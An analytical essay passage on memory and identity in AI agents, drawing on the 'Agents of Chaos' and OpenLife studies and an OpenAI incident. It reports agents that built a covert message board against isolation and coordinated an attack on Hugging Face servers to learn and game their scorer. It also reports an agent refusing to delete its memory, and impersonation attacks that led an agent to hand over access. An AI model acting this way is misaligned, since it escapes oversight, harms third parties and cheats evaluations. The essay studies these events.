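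"Agents of Chaos" reports that most of the agents' actions followed human intervention and that people provided most of the high-level direction. An agent with a long project could have written a to-do list into HEARTBEAT.md and continued at each wake-up without anyone's help. Agents rarely or never did this. They usually asked for detailed instructions instead, and Ash did so even after someone had told it to act autonomously. Broken timers may have discouraged the agents from working this way, but after repairing the setup, the researchers still did not see them do it without explicit instructions.

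When a request seemed to call for it, the agents created processes that kept running after a conversation ended. A researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, and Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition. A researcher asked Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other, and Flux set up a job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and the two agents designed a coordination protocol during it. The researcher had opened the exchange with a question about how agents coordinate, so the protocol counts as encouraged.

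After Ash named several researchers in a public post without asking them, one of them demanded larger and larger amends. Ash deleted the names from its memory and agreed to leave the server, but it refused to delete its memory file, MEMORY.md, saying it would then cease to exist "as a coherent agent".

No particular task seemed to depend on the file, so this looks like evidence that could distinguish notes kept for a task from notes kept for survival. But OpenClaw had given Ash a persona and a memory to keep coherent. On another occasion, Ash also deleted its memory files when it thought its owner had asked it to.

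### Someone posing as the owner

That request came from a researcher who was not Ash's owner, Chris. The researcher first changed the display name on a Discord account to match Chris's and asked Ash for privileged actions in the channel where the two had already been talking. Ash noticed that the account's ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, was not Chris's, and refused.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and it accepted the name without checking the ID. It then deleted its persistent files, changed its name and handed over administrative access. The dashboard shows that at the end of that session, Ash's memory file still called it "Amber" and remained under the researcher's control. A later session restored the old name.

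Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. Ash could have done this itself after the first attempt, because it had permission to edit AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw copies into every channel. Adding Chris's ID and an instruction to check it would have been a simple way to verify identity, though it would still have relied on Discord.

Ash doesn't seem to have learned from the attack. In another test after the two-week study, a researcher impersonated Chris in the same way and gave Ash a false accusation against an invented person. Ash emailed it to everyone on its contact list.

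A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both refused to believe it. They then asked Andy's Discord account whether it was really Andy and accepted the answer, although a thief using the account would have given the same one. Each agent also took the other's agreement as support, even though both were relying on the same Discord account.

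The researcher offered other proof, including a photograph. Doug replied that accepting it would mean "letting you define what counts as proof". The objection is good and applies to any test that a stranger proposes during a dispute. But it also means that the real Andy could not have regained the agents' trust after losing his accounts. They needed a secret or a public key that Andy had given them beforehand. As far as the published account shows, neither agent asked him for one afterwards.

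In another case, the two agents did agree on a precaution, a stricter policy toward a researcher who had asked both of them to move a file. Doug had warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Nobody had told them to discuss her, although Andy had just reminded them to check their email. The policy changed which requests they would accept from this researcher but gave them no new way to establish who was asking.

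Flux came closest to inventing an identity test, after it mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public so that the two could compare. Matching code would not have shown whether there were one or two agents, because a copy would have the same code. Flux realized its mistake after about six minutes.

A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and later added rules that led Ash to try to shut down other agents. Ash could have detected the changes if it had saved a hash of the agreed text, but it trusted whatever the link returned. It also shared the link with another agent unprompted.

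The agents had the tools to make key pairs, and agents in the OpenLife project did build verification on OpenClaw. But Ash failed at an earlier step, because it had not saved the impostor check's key detail, the ID that Discord supplied, anywhere the next conversation would load. What it had learned by checking that ID stayed in the history of the channel where it spotted the impostor.

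## OpenLife: agents asked to keep themselves going

The agents in the Agents of Chaos study seldom continued a project unless somebody prompted them. In the spring of 2026, OpenLife, a project by artificial-life researchers in Japan, used the same OpenClaw software to try to build agents that would continue unprompted. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports on six agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned task, only the aim of continuing to exist. The agents had a great deal of encouragement, and they designed a way to prove their identities to one another that went well beyond the proposals on Moltbook.

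### Six agents and $600

The agents sami and uro used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while liv and ne used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent called me used GPT-5.4, and nyx used Gemma 4 26B on a local machine. A seventh agent, kei, changed code and settings for the project under human oversight and was not meant to live for itself.

The starting balance was $600, and every call to the model reduced it. An agent whose balance reached zero would stop, which the researchers treated as death. They wanted this to give the agents a practical reason to save money, wait, or change strategy.

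The researchers also supplied the memory. On top of OpenClaw's text files, OpenLife builds a graph for each agent from short statements about what the agent has done and learned. A language model judges from their meaning whether two statements are related, how (by cause, time or motive, for example) and how strongly. After about ten weeks, the main connected part of sami's graph had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links. In a twelve-question test, answers that drew on the graph scored 2.53 out of 3 for relevance, compared with 2.36 when a model read an index of the whole memory. That difference means little with so few questions, but the graph used only 721 tokens per question, compared with 20,226 for the index.

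Background software, not the agents, builds this memory. It extracts, links and prunes the statements whether or not an agent tries to keep records.

### A note for the next session

The agents had more control over the text files that describe who they are and how they should act. Like other OpenClaw agents, they could rewrite these files for their next session, though in OpenLife a background process also suggested edits.

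The clearest example comes from the first three days, when OpenClaw's timer woke the first agent every five minutes. Each time, the agent read the diary, found nothing to do and went back to sleep, and these wake-ups used up most of its daily budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote SOUL.md, its persona file, around a message to its next self: "good morning. Start reading here." Masumori and colleagues conclude that a threat to an agent's persistence can reorganise how it describes itself, but they don't take the episode as proof of a stable identity.

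A more ordinary explanation comes from sami's public blog posts about the experiment. They need caution, because they are the output of a language model that was trying to earn money from its life story, but they contain details that the paper lacks. In *$600 to Live*, sami openlife (2026) reports that its instructions were to "Live freely". During account setup on the third day, a researcher pointed out that "openlife" was the name of the framework and asked whether it wanted a name of its own. That afternoon the researcher told it that the $600 had to last thirty days, after which it would have to earn its living or die. An agent that has just heard this, and that can edit the first file its next session will read, has reason to write a note there even without a crisis of identity.

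The agents later worked out what such notes should contain. In samiopenlife's *THEIR THERE Vol. 1*, a collection of the agents' writing, ne warns that a successor with only a task list may work through stale notifications. It recommends also passing on the reasons for the work and the assumptions that the last session had dropped, which might have helped Devin.

### Three ways to prove an agent is alive

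One agent, liv, accepted a key to an online service from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents responded by recording a trust level for each contact in memory, where later sessions could find it. Ash, by contrast, spotted an impostor but left no record that later sessions could find.

They also worried about a different kind of fraud, in which a person prompts a model by hand and passes off the output as the work of an autonomous agent. To deal with this, sami proposed three kinds of evidence, and the others adopted them:

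- a credential for getting through an authentication gateway without help
- a continuous record of running on one's own budget
- signatures from established agents that recognise the newcomer as a continuing peer

The gateway seems to have grown out of AI Verify, a reverse CAPTCHA that admits programs and keeps people out. The agent reports in *Day 6* (sami openlife) that it designed the prototype and that sub-agents it had started wrote the code in under an hour. It then planned an identity service called theirspace (sami openlife, *I Have 12 Accounts and None of Them Are Mine*). An agent would solve a challenge that is easy for a model and tedious for a person, receive an address, and raise its trust score by passing again at intervals. According to *We Are Leaving Traces* (sami, 2026), liv and ne had both passed a challenge of this kind by the end of May, though ne first spent some time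 submitting answers to the wrong web address.

In the one informal attempt to break in, described in *Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026), a human collaborator tried to enter AI Bar, a chat room behind a similar challenge, through its web page and failed. But the agents were worried about people who prompt a model by hand, and such a person can give the challenge to the model. A strict time limit would make this awkward, but a short script would get around the limit. Passing therefore shows that a model took part, but not that nobody was directing it.

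The reliability of an agent's record of running on its own budget depends on who keeps it. *I Built My Own Proof-of-Life Page* (sami openlife, 2026) describes a status page that sami put up on its ninth day, showing its age, its remaining money and what it was doing. The page read these from a file that sami updated at each wake-up, and anyone with access to the server could have entered different numbers. Billing records from the model's provider would be harder to fake, but they would identify the paying customer, who was not the agent.

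A record can become inaccurate even when it is kept honestly. Masumori and colleagues date sami's first sale to Day 85, but *What It's Like to Read a Paper About Yourself* (samiopenlife, 2026) dates it to 14 June, which is Day 80 counting from sami's first session on 27 March. The same essay discusses a follow-up paper that counts 117 days for sami up to 14 July, although the calendar gives 110. The two counts might have used different starting dates. But kei had asked sami to check its own description in that paper, and sami found nothing wrong, though it remembered none of the period.

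### Signing another agent's memory

Masumori and colleagues consider the peer signatures the hardest of the three to forge. The agents sign hashes of one another's memory in an arrangement called a Web of Trust, a name taken from email encryption, where people sign one another's keys to confirm who owns them. Signing memory is less common, and an invented example shows what it adds and where it fails.

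Suppose that agent A's whole memory is the sentence "My June rent is paid". As a crude hash, count the letters, which gives 16. Agent B has dealt with A for months. B has the toy RSA key used earlier, with (33, 3) as the public part and 7 as the private part, and it signs A's hash:

16⁷ mod 33 = 25.

A then meets agent D, which has never heard of it but already trusts B and has B's public key. A shows D its memory and the signature. D counts the letters, gets 16, and checks:

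25³ mod 33 = 15,625 mod 33 = 16.

The numbers match, so D knows that B endorsed this memory. If B is careful about what it signs, D has some reason to think that A has a history.

The next day A corrects its memory to "My June rent is not paid", which has 19 letters. The old signature still gives 16, so D would reject it, and A has to go back to B for a new one:

19⁷ mod 33 = 13, and 13³ mod 33 = 19.

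(Counting letters would miss a change from "June" to "July". A real hash would catch it.)

This would happen constantly for OpenLife's agents. Every handoff note selects and compresses what came before, as samiopenlife observes in *My Continuity Is Not Testimonial. It Is Editorial*, and the background software keeps adjusting the graph. In early April sami was waking every 30 minutes. At that rate, an agent that wrote one diary entry per wake-up and wanted all five peers to endorse each new version would need 240 signatures a day. A script could easily produce them, but then nobody would be looking at what they endorsed. The agents could reduce the number by signing once a day, or by signing only a file that rarely changes, such as SOUL.md, but the proof would then cover less of the memory.

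B also has trouble deciding whether to sign, because it can see that A's memory has changed but can't tell from the hash who changed it. In *How I Rebuild My Identity Every 2 Hours* (sami openlife, 2026), the agent notes that if somebody edited its files between sessions, its next session would take the edits for genuine memories. It would then ask its peers in good faith to sign the altered version.

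A hash chain deals with part of this. Each new hash covers the current memory together with the previous hash:

hₜ = H(mₜ, hₜ₋₁),

where H is the hash function and mₜ is the memory at step t. Anyone with the earlier versions can then check the order in which the memory changed, and a peer that signed hₜ₋₁ has a definite starting point for judging hₜ. An agent unconnected with OpenLife described a signed chain over its own memory files in *From Hash Chains to Signed Chains* (2026), a blog post from 23 February. That was a month before sami's first session. Moltbook agents had been discussing chains of vouching too, and sami had a Moltbook account from its third day. The OpenLife agents may well have combined these ideas for themselves, but the ingredients were already public.

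Copying is a more serious problem. If somebody copies A's memory file to another machine, the copy has the same hash, and B's signature is valid for it too. As sami pointed out, two copies with the same files would both believe they were sami. D could ask A to sign a fresh random number with A's private key, which a thief with only the memory file couldn't do. But if A keeps the key in the same folder, the thief has probably copied it too.

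The peers could still help, because the two copies would soon write different diary entries and each would need new signatures. B would then have two agents claiming to be A, with the same early entries but different recent ones. It might notice the fork and refuse to sign either version, or it might sign for whichever asked first. The real A can't be identified mathematically, so in practice the peers would decide which copy continues as A.

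The scheme also assumes that the peers are independent. One person could start ten agents and have them sign for each other, so D has to know some of the signers in some other way. In OpenLife, sami describes writing to liv "from across the same machine". If the agents' private keys were on that machine too, anyone with full control of it could have signed as all of them.

The agents also designed an "Escape Pod" protocol that lets an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere only after the group agrees that the agent's host machine has failed.

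### What is missing from the account

Masumori and colleagues cover this identity scheme in one paragraph. They don't report how many signatures the agents exchanged, whether an impostor ever tried to get one, or whether an agent ever turned somebody away after a failed check. They also don't explain where the private keys were kept or what a peer looked at before signing. It is therefore hard to tell whether the agents used the scheme daily or it was a prototype they tried a few times.

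It is also unclear who wrote the code. The paper credits the agents with building these institutions, but kei made software changes under human oversight, and OpenLife has a background process that builds skills an agent lacks. Posts by sami give conflicting accounts. In April, sami was building theirspace with kei, but in a shorter version of *We Are Leaving Traces*, sami claims to have built it alone.

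The agents do not appear to have used signatures everywhere, even late on. On 1 August, sami used a page run by liv to request a new name for an item, and entered "sami" as the requester's name. According to *What It's Like to Name Something* (samiopenlife, 2026), the page recorded the agent as "anon", so it apparently lost even the handle. In an essay that spring, liv had already called for an end to the "season of verification", because liv felt it had become too focused on proving that it existed.

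### The prompt that the researchers rewrote

OpenClaw's standard prompt told the agent it was a personal assistant with no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. It also made the agent stay silent when it had nothing to do. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed these defaults. They told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world", and changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts the agents read. At about the same time, they merged each agent's separate conversations into one continuous record.

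The researchers sorted about 10,500 Discord messages, counting each as a reaction if a person or another agent had written in the previous 15 minutes and as spontaneous otherwise. In the first weeks, nearly all messages were reactions. After the changes, spontaneous messages rose steeply until they made up most of the total.

Removing a default that keeps agents quiet when idle should by itself produce more unprompted messages, even if the agents have no interest in surviving. The new identity, the new labels and the merged record could each have contributed too, so the shift isn't clear evidence that agents began trying to preserve themselves once a ban on self-preservation was lifted. Masumori and colleagues believe the reframing plausibly drove much of the shift, and they accept that they can't separate its effect from anything that emerged by itself.

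There may also have been an earlier edit. In *My System Prompt Said 'Don't Try to Survive.'*, the agent sami openlife reports that a researcher showed it the clause on Day 5 (31 March) and asked what should change. Sami recommended dropping the assistant label and the bans on self-preservation and acquiring resources, while keeping the bans on replication and seeking power, and they made those edits together. The paper doesn't mention this. If it happened as described, sami spent almost a month without the ban on self-preservation while the agents' messages were still mostly reactive, which suggests that the ban was not the only thing holding them back. In the same post, sami claims that it had set 47 alarms to wake itself and applied to platforms that pay for work while the ban was still in force, so the budget and the order to earn a living evidently influenced it more than the ban did.

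The 15-minute rule counts a larger share of an agent's messages as spontaneous when others post less, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. If others post at random times, averaging n messages an hour, and the agent posts without regard to them, the chance that nobody else has posted in the previous 15 minutes is e^(−n/4). About 14% of the agent's messages would count as spontaneous if others posted eight messages an hour, and 78% if they posted one. This probably doesn't explain the first rise, which came while the agents were still posting heavily. It could help explain why the spontaneous share stayed high after 9 May, when a daily spending limit cut the number of messages.

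The researchers could have isolated the clause's effect by running two copies of each agent from the same files and changing only that clause in one of them. They defend their looser method by saying that they were building something to find out what it needs, and that a frozen system can't show how agents change their surroundings. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the cause of the rise remains unknown.

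### Other help the agents had

People created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added tools, often at an agent's request. When sami decided that three features of its software were making it passive, kei implemented the fixes it proposed within the hour. The researchers did not direct the agents' day-to-day behaviour, but what the agents could do and were likely to notice kept changing.

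The agents also knew a good deal about the experiment. Masumori and colleagues didn't describe the study as an artificial-life project in the early prompts, but they didn't hide that framing, and several agents discussed the research and suggested changes to it. The researchers acknowledge that this may have primed some of the agents' self-reflection. By August, sami was both a subject and a named author of the follow-up paper.

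Encouragement to work on identity was more specific. On the evening sami built AI Verify, its collaborator invited it to join Their Inc., a company that builds infrastructure for AI to take part in society and one of Masumori's affiliations. By sami's account the prototype came before the invitation, so the job offer can't have prompted the original idea, though it may well explain why the agents kept working on proof of identity for weeks afterwards.

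### Better at tasks than at survival

No agent earned enough to keep itself running. From 9 May, the researchers gave each agent $15 a day. An agent first earned its own money in mid-June, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays.

Masumori and colleagues conclude from this that language models that competently solve assigned problems are "markedly weaker" at finding and solving the problems that bear on their own survival. Some support comes from sami's first week, when it submitted three pieces of code to a software project in 20 minutes and had one accepted, but found it much harder to choose work that somebody would pay for. The researchers suggest adding a separate layer that sets goals and passes concrete tasks to the part that is good at solving them.

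However, the agents were also trying to earn money on websites that blocked them by requiring phone numbers and CAPTCHAs, and GitHub banned sami's account. A capable person under the same restrictions might also have earned little. The researchers accept that both the agents and the restrictions mattered, but they had no comparison to show how much was due to the agents. Such a comparison might place agents in a market where they can open accounts and receive payment, then tell some to earn money and leave others to discover that they need to.

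Although the agents had a stated interest in surviving and too little income to do so, Masumori and colleagues observed no harmful escalation, seizing of resources or attempts to escape containment. They rightly don't call this a safety guarantee, because people controlled the money, watched the agents and could stop any of them. From May, the allowance also removed much of the financial pressure.

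### How far the memory and the proof were the agents' own

Most of the memory in OpenLife counts as instructed or encouraged. The researchers provided the graph, the files and the wake-ups that made records necessary, and the agents' whole purpose was to continue from one session to the next. The note in SOUL.md was in sami's own words, but sami wrote it after a conversation about names and death, in a file meant to be rewritten. The trust levels for contacts are the strongest example of unprompted memory, since the agents apparently started them in response to their own mistakes, although they stored them in a memory that somebody else had built.

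The agents did more of the work on identity themselves. People provided their accounts and suggested that sami choose a name, but there is no sign that anybody asked for three kinds of proof or for signatures on memory. The scheme still counts as encouraged, because a role built around persistence and colleagues whose company works on AI identity were both strong influences in that direction. It is good evidence that agents with this much support can design a plausible proof of identity, but weak evidence that they would do so without it.

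## The message board that OpenAI's agents turned into shared memory

The OpenLife agents built on memory that researchers had given them. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. It gave them no shared memory and did not ask them to create any. Within a week, about 1,200 of them were using a shared store of more than 70,000 messages and files, which they had built inside a service for installing software.

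### The tasks and the shared store

The tasks came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent is given a program with a particular vulnerability and must use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. This was unintentional, but it left agents assigned those programs with no honest way to finish.

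Stuck agents seem to have been the board's main users. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents installed software through Artifactory, the package service where OpenAI's agents had left notes before. They all used the same copy, which wasn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. An agent with permission to install packages could also create folders, and the others could read the folders' names.

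From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of the agents used the board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly trying to learn how their tasks would be scored. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI let them spend six days at its offices with the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

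| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking for a file, and others find such notes and add their own |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents takes Artifactory down, and OpenAI investigates |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a new copy of Artifactory, which erases the board |
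| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its security evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents start one new board by 17:00 UTC and the main one at about 23:00 |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, starts stopping runs and connects it to the attack |

Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made that connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

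### Notes since May

Agents that had nothing to do with hacking started the first board. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training on 8 May needed files from Google Drive to complete a spreadsheet but had no internet access. While trying to reach them through Artifactory, it accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database and reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it. It left a note asking for the file, though it doubted this would work. The next day, other agents exploring Artifactory found notes like this and added their own.

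These agents built the first board through a shared login that OpenAI had issued for installing packages. They used the service in a way nobody had intended, but they didn't need to hack anything.

OpenAI's blog post describes the start of such boards slightly differently. It says an agent would often leave a note or file somewhere, "usually as a form of external memory", and others would notice and realise they could communicate there. On this account, private memory comes first and shared memory grows out of it. But the beginnings that OpenAI describes in detail don't fit. The file of 8 May was an accident, and both the note of 12 May and the first message on the main July board were requests to other agents. OpenAI may be drawing on cases it hasn't published. On the published evidence, agents set out to communicate, and their messages became memory because the text stayed where they had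 put it.

*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) says the agents worked together for months before the attack. That is true of OpenAI's agents taken together, but it could suggest that a single group ran the whole time. Agents working on spreadsheets and proteins wrote the first notes in May, and OpenAI erased the board before the July agents started.

The habit seems to have been widespread. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create and use several kinds of improvised board since at least May. Wijk and colleagues also cite reports of such boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. If those reports are right, the way OpenAI trained its models doesn't fully explain the habit, though other companies may well train their models in similar ways.

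### From one request to 70,000 messages

The agent PHASEONE10841 was given a vulnerability that could not reveal the flag, because the program discarded the output that the vulnerability affected. The agent found that it could create folders in Artifactory, and it spent hours testing whether this would help it cheat. Seven hours after the discovery, it had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed other agents using Artifactory. It then thought of using folder names as messages, and in the first one it asked for ideas.

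Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Posting then slowed to 765 messages over the next three hours, bringing the totals to 76 agents and 1,953 messages. Many more agents joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and traffic peaked on the 11th. The board's final size therefore depended a good deal on how many agents OpenAI launched, as well as on how readily the agents used it.

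By the end of 13 July, the agents had posted about 70,300 messages that Wijk and colleagues could categorise, along with about 5,200 files. Just over half of the messages shared information or ideas, and 27% were questions or requests. Most of the files were compressed archives. A folder name holds little text, so the agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces and wrote scripts to reassemble them. These pieces make up most of the 1.2 million entries that OpenAI recovered, so counting entries would make the board look far busier than it was.

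Many messages were so compressed that an outsider could hardly follow them. PHASEONE10841's first request was a few words about a bug with "no consumer", yet other agents often understood messages like this at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because most of the agents ran the same model on similar tasks. If so, an agent reading another's note was reading shorthand similar to its own. Devin's notes to itself left out details it later needed, but an agent on the board could post a question and often get an answer from the agent that had written the note.

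### Messages that outlasted their writers

The board was memory as well as a place to exchange messages, because an agent could use a post after the agent that wrote it had stopped running. The volume of messages alone doesn't show this, since a chat room would also have produced thousands.

On 9 July, an agent called 53927 volunteered for an experiment that might crash it beyond recovery. It announced what it was about to do and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents had posted that the loss looked permanent and that nobody should repeat the test. Agents were much more cautious about such experiments afterwards. Agent 53927 had stopped and could not pass on the lesson itself, but its announcement and the warnings remained for others to read.

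Some agents arranged to post to the board after their runs had ended. An agent normally stops when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scorer run. On the morning of 9 July, an agent called 49903 suggested leaving behind a script that would post a message when the scorer checked the flag. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it, and a few succeeded, but interest then faded. PHASEONE[big], a later agent whose full name OpenAI redacted, read the early reports and assigned other agents to continue. On 11 July, a volunteer agent's script posted the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The project had drawn on the work of agents that were no longer running.

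At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside them ended their runs. All eleven agents that an AI classifier had identified as leading coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. Their messages remained, but activity fell sharply. How much the loss of the coordinators mattered is hard to know, because fewer agents were left and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages.

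They don't report how often an agent acted on a message whose writer had already stopped running, which would be the best measure of how far the board served as memory across runs. They matched many important messages to the agents that wrote and read them and estimated when each action took place, so someone with access to those records could probably work out the figure.

### Resets and backups

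The board could also preserve a record of an agent's own past. Each agent ran its commands in a container, an isolated virtual computer, and some containers crashed and returned to an earlier state. These resets also returned the agent's memory to an earlier point, but its posts stayed on the board. One agent found its own messages there but did not remember sending them, because a reset had erased its memory of that period.

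Wijk and colleagues observe that agents "seemingly" began to back up their notes on the board so that the notes would survive resets. If so, the agents foresaw that they would forget something and saved it without being told to, a behaviour that was hard to find in single coding agents. But the report gives this observation only one sentence, with no count or example. There is some indirect support. The agent that urged 53927 to run its experiment told it to make a backup first, and the investigators' file-search patterns include names that begin with BACKUP. Those files could have held software as easily as notes.

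Resets erased perhaps 3–4% of the agents' activity after they joined the board, so the danger to most agents was modest. The agents still studied resets closely and built automatic logs to record when they happened, mainly because they hoped a reset would replace the program they had to attack with an easier version. Some even tried to cause resets, at the risk of crashing permanently, which suggests they had no strong wish to protect their own memory or keep running.

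The agents also made mistakes when predicting resets. One agent predicted a wave of resets from very little data, and others quickly showed that it was wrong. Another made a similar forecast and persuaded some agents to hurry their plans, but no reset came at the predicted time. The message board let agents correct one another, but it also spread bad guesses.

### A dossier for a successor

About ten hours after the board began, PHASEONE[big] arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It chose its name to distinguish itself from the earlier agent and asked for "prior full notes" in return for credit and collaboration. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research" and posted its findings and unfinished projects as an encoded file in several parts. PHASEONE[big] called the other agent its predecessor and decided it didn't need to repeat an inspection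 that was done according to the notes.

This is the clearest case on the board of one run passing its work to another, and it shows that an agent can prepare a useful successor. But PHASEONE10841 was still running and tested another agent's discovery later that day, so it's unclear how well the notes would have worked if PHASEONE[big] had been unable to ask questions.

PHASEONE10841 gave its work to a rival for the same task because the rival had more budget left to finish it. This also suggests that it kept its notes to get the task done, since an agent that wanted above all to continue existing would gain little from giving its work away.

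PHASEONE[big] went on to organise much of the board. It sent about a tenth of all assignments when it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received an assignment that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big].

PHASEONE10841 passed on a serious error along with its findings. The agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also examine their transcripts to check that they had used the intended vulnerability. PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the scorer was strict about this. But OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and passed.

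PHASEONE[big] then set agents to work on getting past the imagined check, and hundreds of them took part over the following days. Their belief was reasonable, since the published version of the test does include the check. But the board made the error worse, because each newcomer could start from the others' conclusion instead of testing it. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought that just seeing it would spoil their score.

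### How the mailboxes spread

The board soon held more text than an agent could read at once. On the evening of 9 July, less than a day after the first message, an agent reported that a list of the top-level entries was 14 megabytes. At four characters per token, that is about 3.5 million tokens, more than three times the one-million-token context window mentioned earlier. An agent therefore had to search the board for what it needed or risk never seeing it.

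The agents had already made some messages easier to find by starting them with "zz". The usual tool for listing entries sorted them in reverse alphabetical order, so these messages came first. Many questions also ended with a label for the reply, so the agent that asked could search for the answer later.

At 21:13 UTC on 9 July, an agent called AIC71C created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it. It announced the mailbox on the board, but nobody ever used it.

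About five hours later, agent 23619E had the same trouble with the crowded list. It thought of asking others to post inside a folder of its own, and noted in its reasoning that this would be a new convention. Wijk and colleagues believe that it had not seen the first mailbox. A few minutes later, 23619E tried to reply to another agent, 23619B, in that agent's mailbox, found that there wasn't one, and posted in the main list as usual. Five hours later, 23619B left a message in 23619E's mailbox, and it later made its own.

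The first clear case of copying came after another agent opened a mailbox on 10 July. Within seven minutes, a different agent had inspected it, reasoned that a mailbox would be smaller than the whole list, and made its own. That mailbox eventually held 124 entries. The investigators counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

The second invention doesn't show that anything had passed between the two agents, since agents running the same model might well solve the same problem in the same way. The copying agent, however, learned a new practice from a folder that another agent had left, so for that agent the board was a memory of how to do things as well as of what others had found.

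### The wipe of 6 July

Erasing the first board created a natural test of whether agents built boards only because they kept finding old messages. If so, the practice should have stopped, at least for a while. OpenAI had also removed the shared login from new runs and blocked some routes that agents had abused. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

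The first of the new runs in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Within about 20 hours, agents were communicating through Artifactory again, using a different method. Six hours later, PHASEONE10841 started the main board without knowing about the other new board. The practice didn't depend on stored messages.

The agents' use of the new board may have depended on the model's training, however. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research agents behind the new board had been trained while the first board existed. If agents that used the first board scored better, training could have built the habit into the model's parameters, and erasing the messages would not have removed it. The wipe therefore can't show what a model would do if it had never encountered a board.

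PHASEONE10841's reasoning is weak evidence that it hadn't learned to look for a message board. The agent took seven hours to go from creating folders to using them for messages, and it treated the idea as new. An agent that had learned to look for a message board might have done this sooner. But a model's reasoning doesn't show everything its training made likely.

The speed with which the boards returned also says less about the typical agent than it seems to. Suppose each agent has a small chance p of starting a board. With N agents, the chance that at least one of them does so is

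1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in 10,000 and N is 20,000, this comes to about 86%. A tendency that rarely appears in a single run can therefore be almost certain to appear in a large batch, and one board is enough because other agents can find it. OpenAI says it was rare for isolated agents to find side channels during training. The 1,200 agents on the main July board were at most 6% of those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

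A better test would give the same tasks and the same shared store to two versions of a model, one trained where agents could reach a message board and one trained in proper isolation. OpenAI could not easily run this test on the model from the incident, which it has deactivated, encrypted and made inaccessible to its own researchers. It could run the test on a new model if it kept the test off any important network.

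### How far the board was unasked

Wijk and colleagues describe no instruction to share notes. Each agent was instructed to use one specific vulnerability and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. At least one agent reasoned that the board was risky because its task didn't include instructions for agents to help one another.

On the grades used here, PHASEONE10841's first message was against the setup, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. The same is true of the agents that started the other July boards. But most of the 1,200 agents didn't start a board. They came across one full of messages from other agents, some about their own task, which encouraged them to join in, and they did.

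It would be fairer to call some of the agents "instructed". Wijk and colleagues point out that agents may have taken requests and assignments on the board as instructions. When one agent was asked by another to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its own attempt, it reasoned, "We should obey collective". An agent that opens a mailbox because another agent told it to is following an order, even though no person gave it. The figure of 1,200 is therefore evidence that agents readily join a shared memory, but only a handful of the 1,200 are evidence that agents will create one.

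Training could explain part of both. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Such an agent might treat a stranger's message as coming from a teammate, and might look for teammates when it was stuck. Investigating this was outside the report's scope, so it remains one person's plausible suggestion. If it is right, the agents' use of the board is less surprising, but it was still uninstructed, because no one had asked them to collaborate on these tasks.

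### What the investigators could check

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They saw only one transcript from before the wipe, so they relied mainly on OpenAI's account for the history of the first board and the claim that every message on it was erased.

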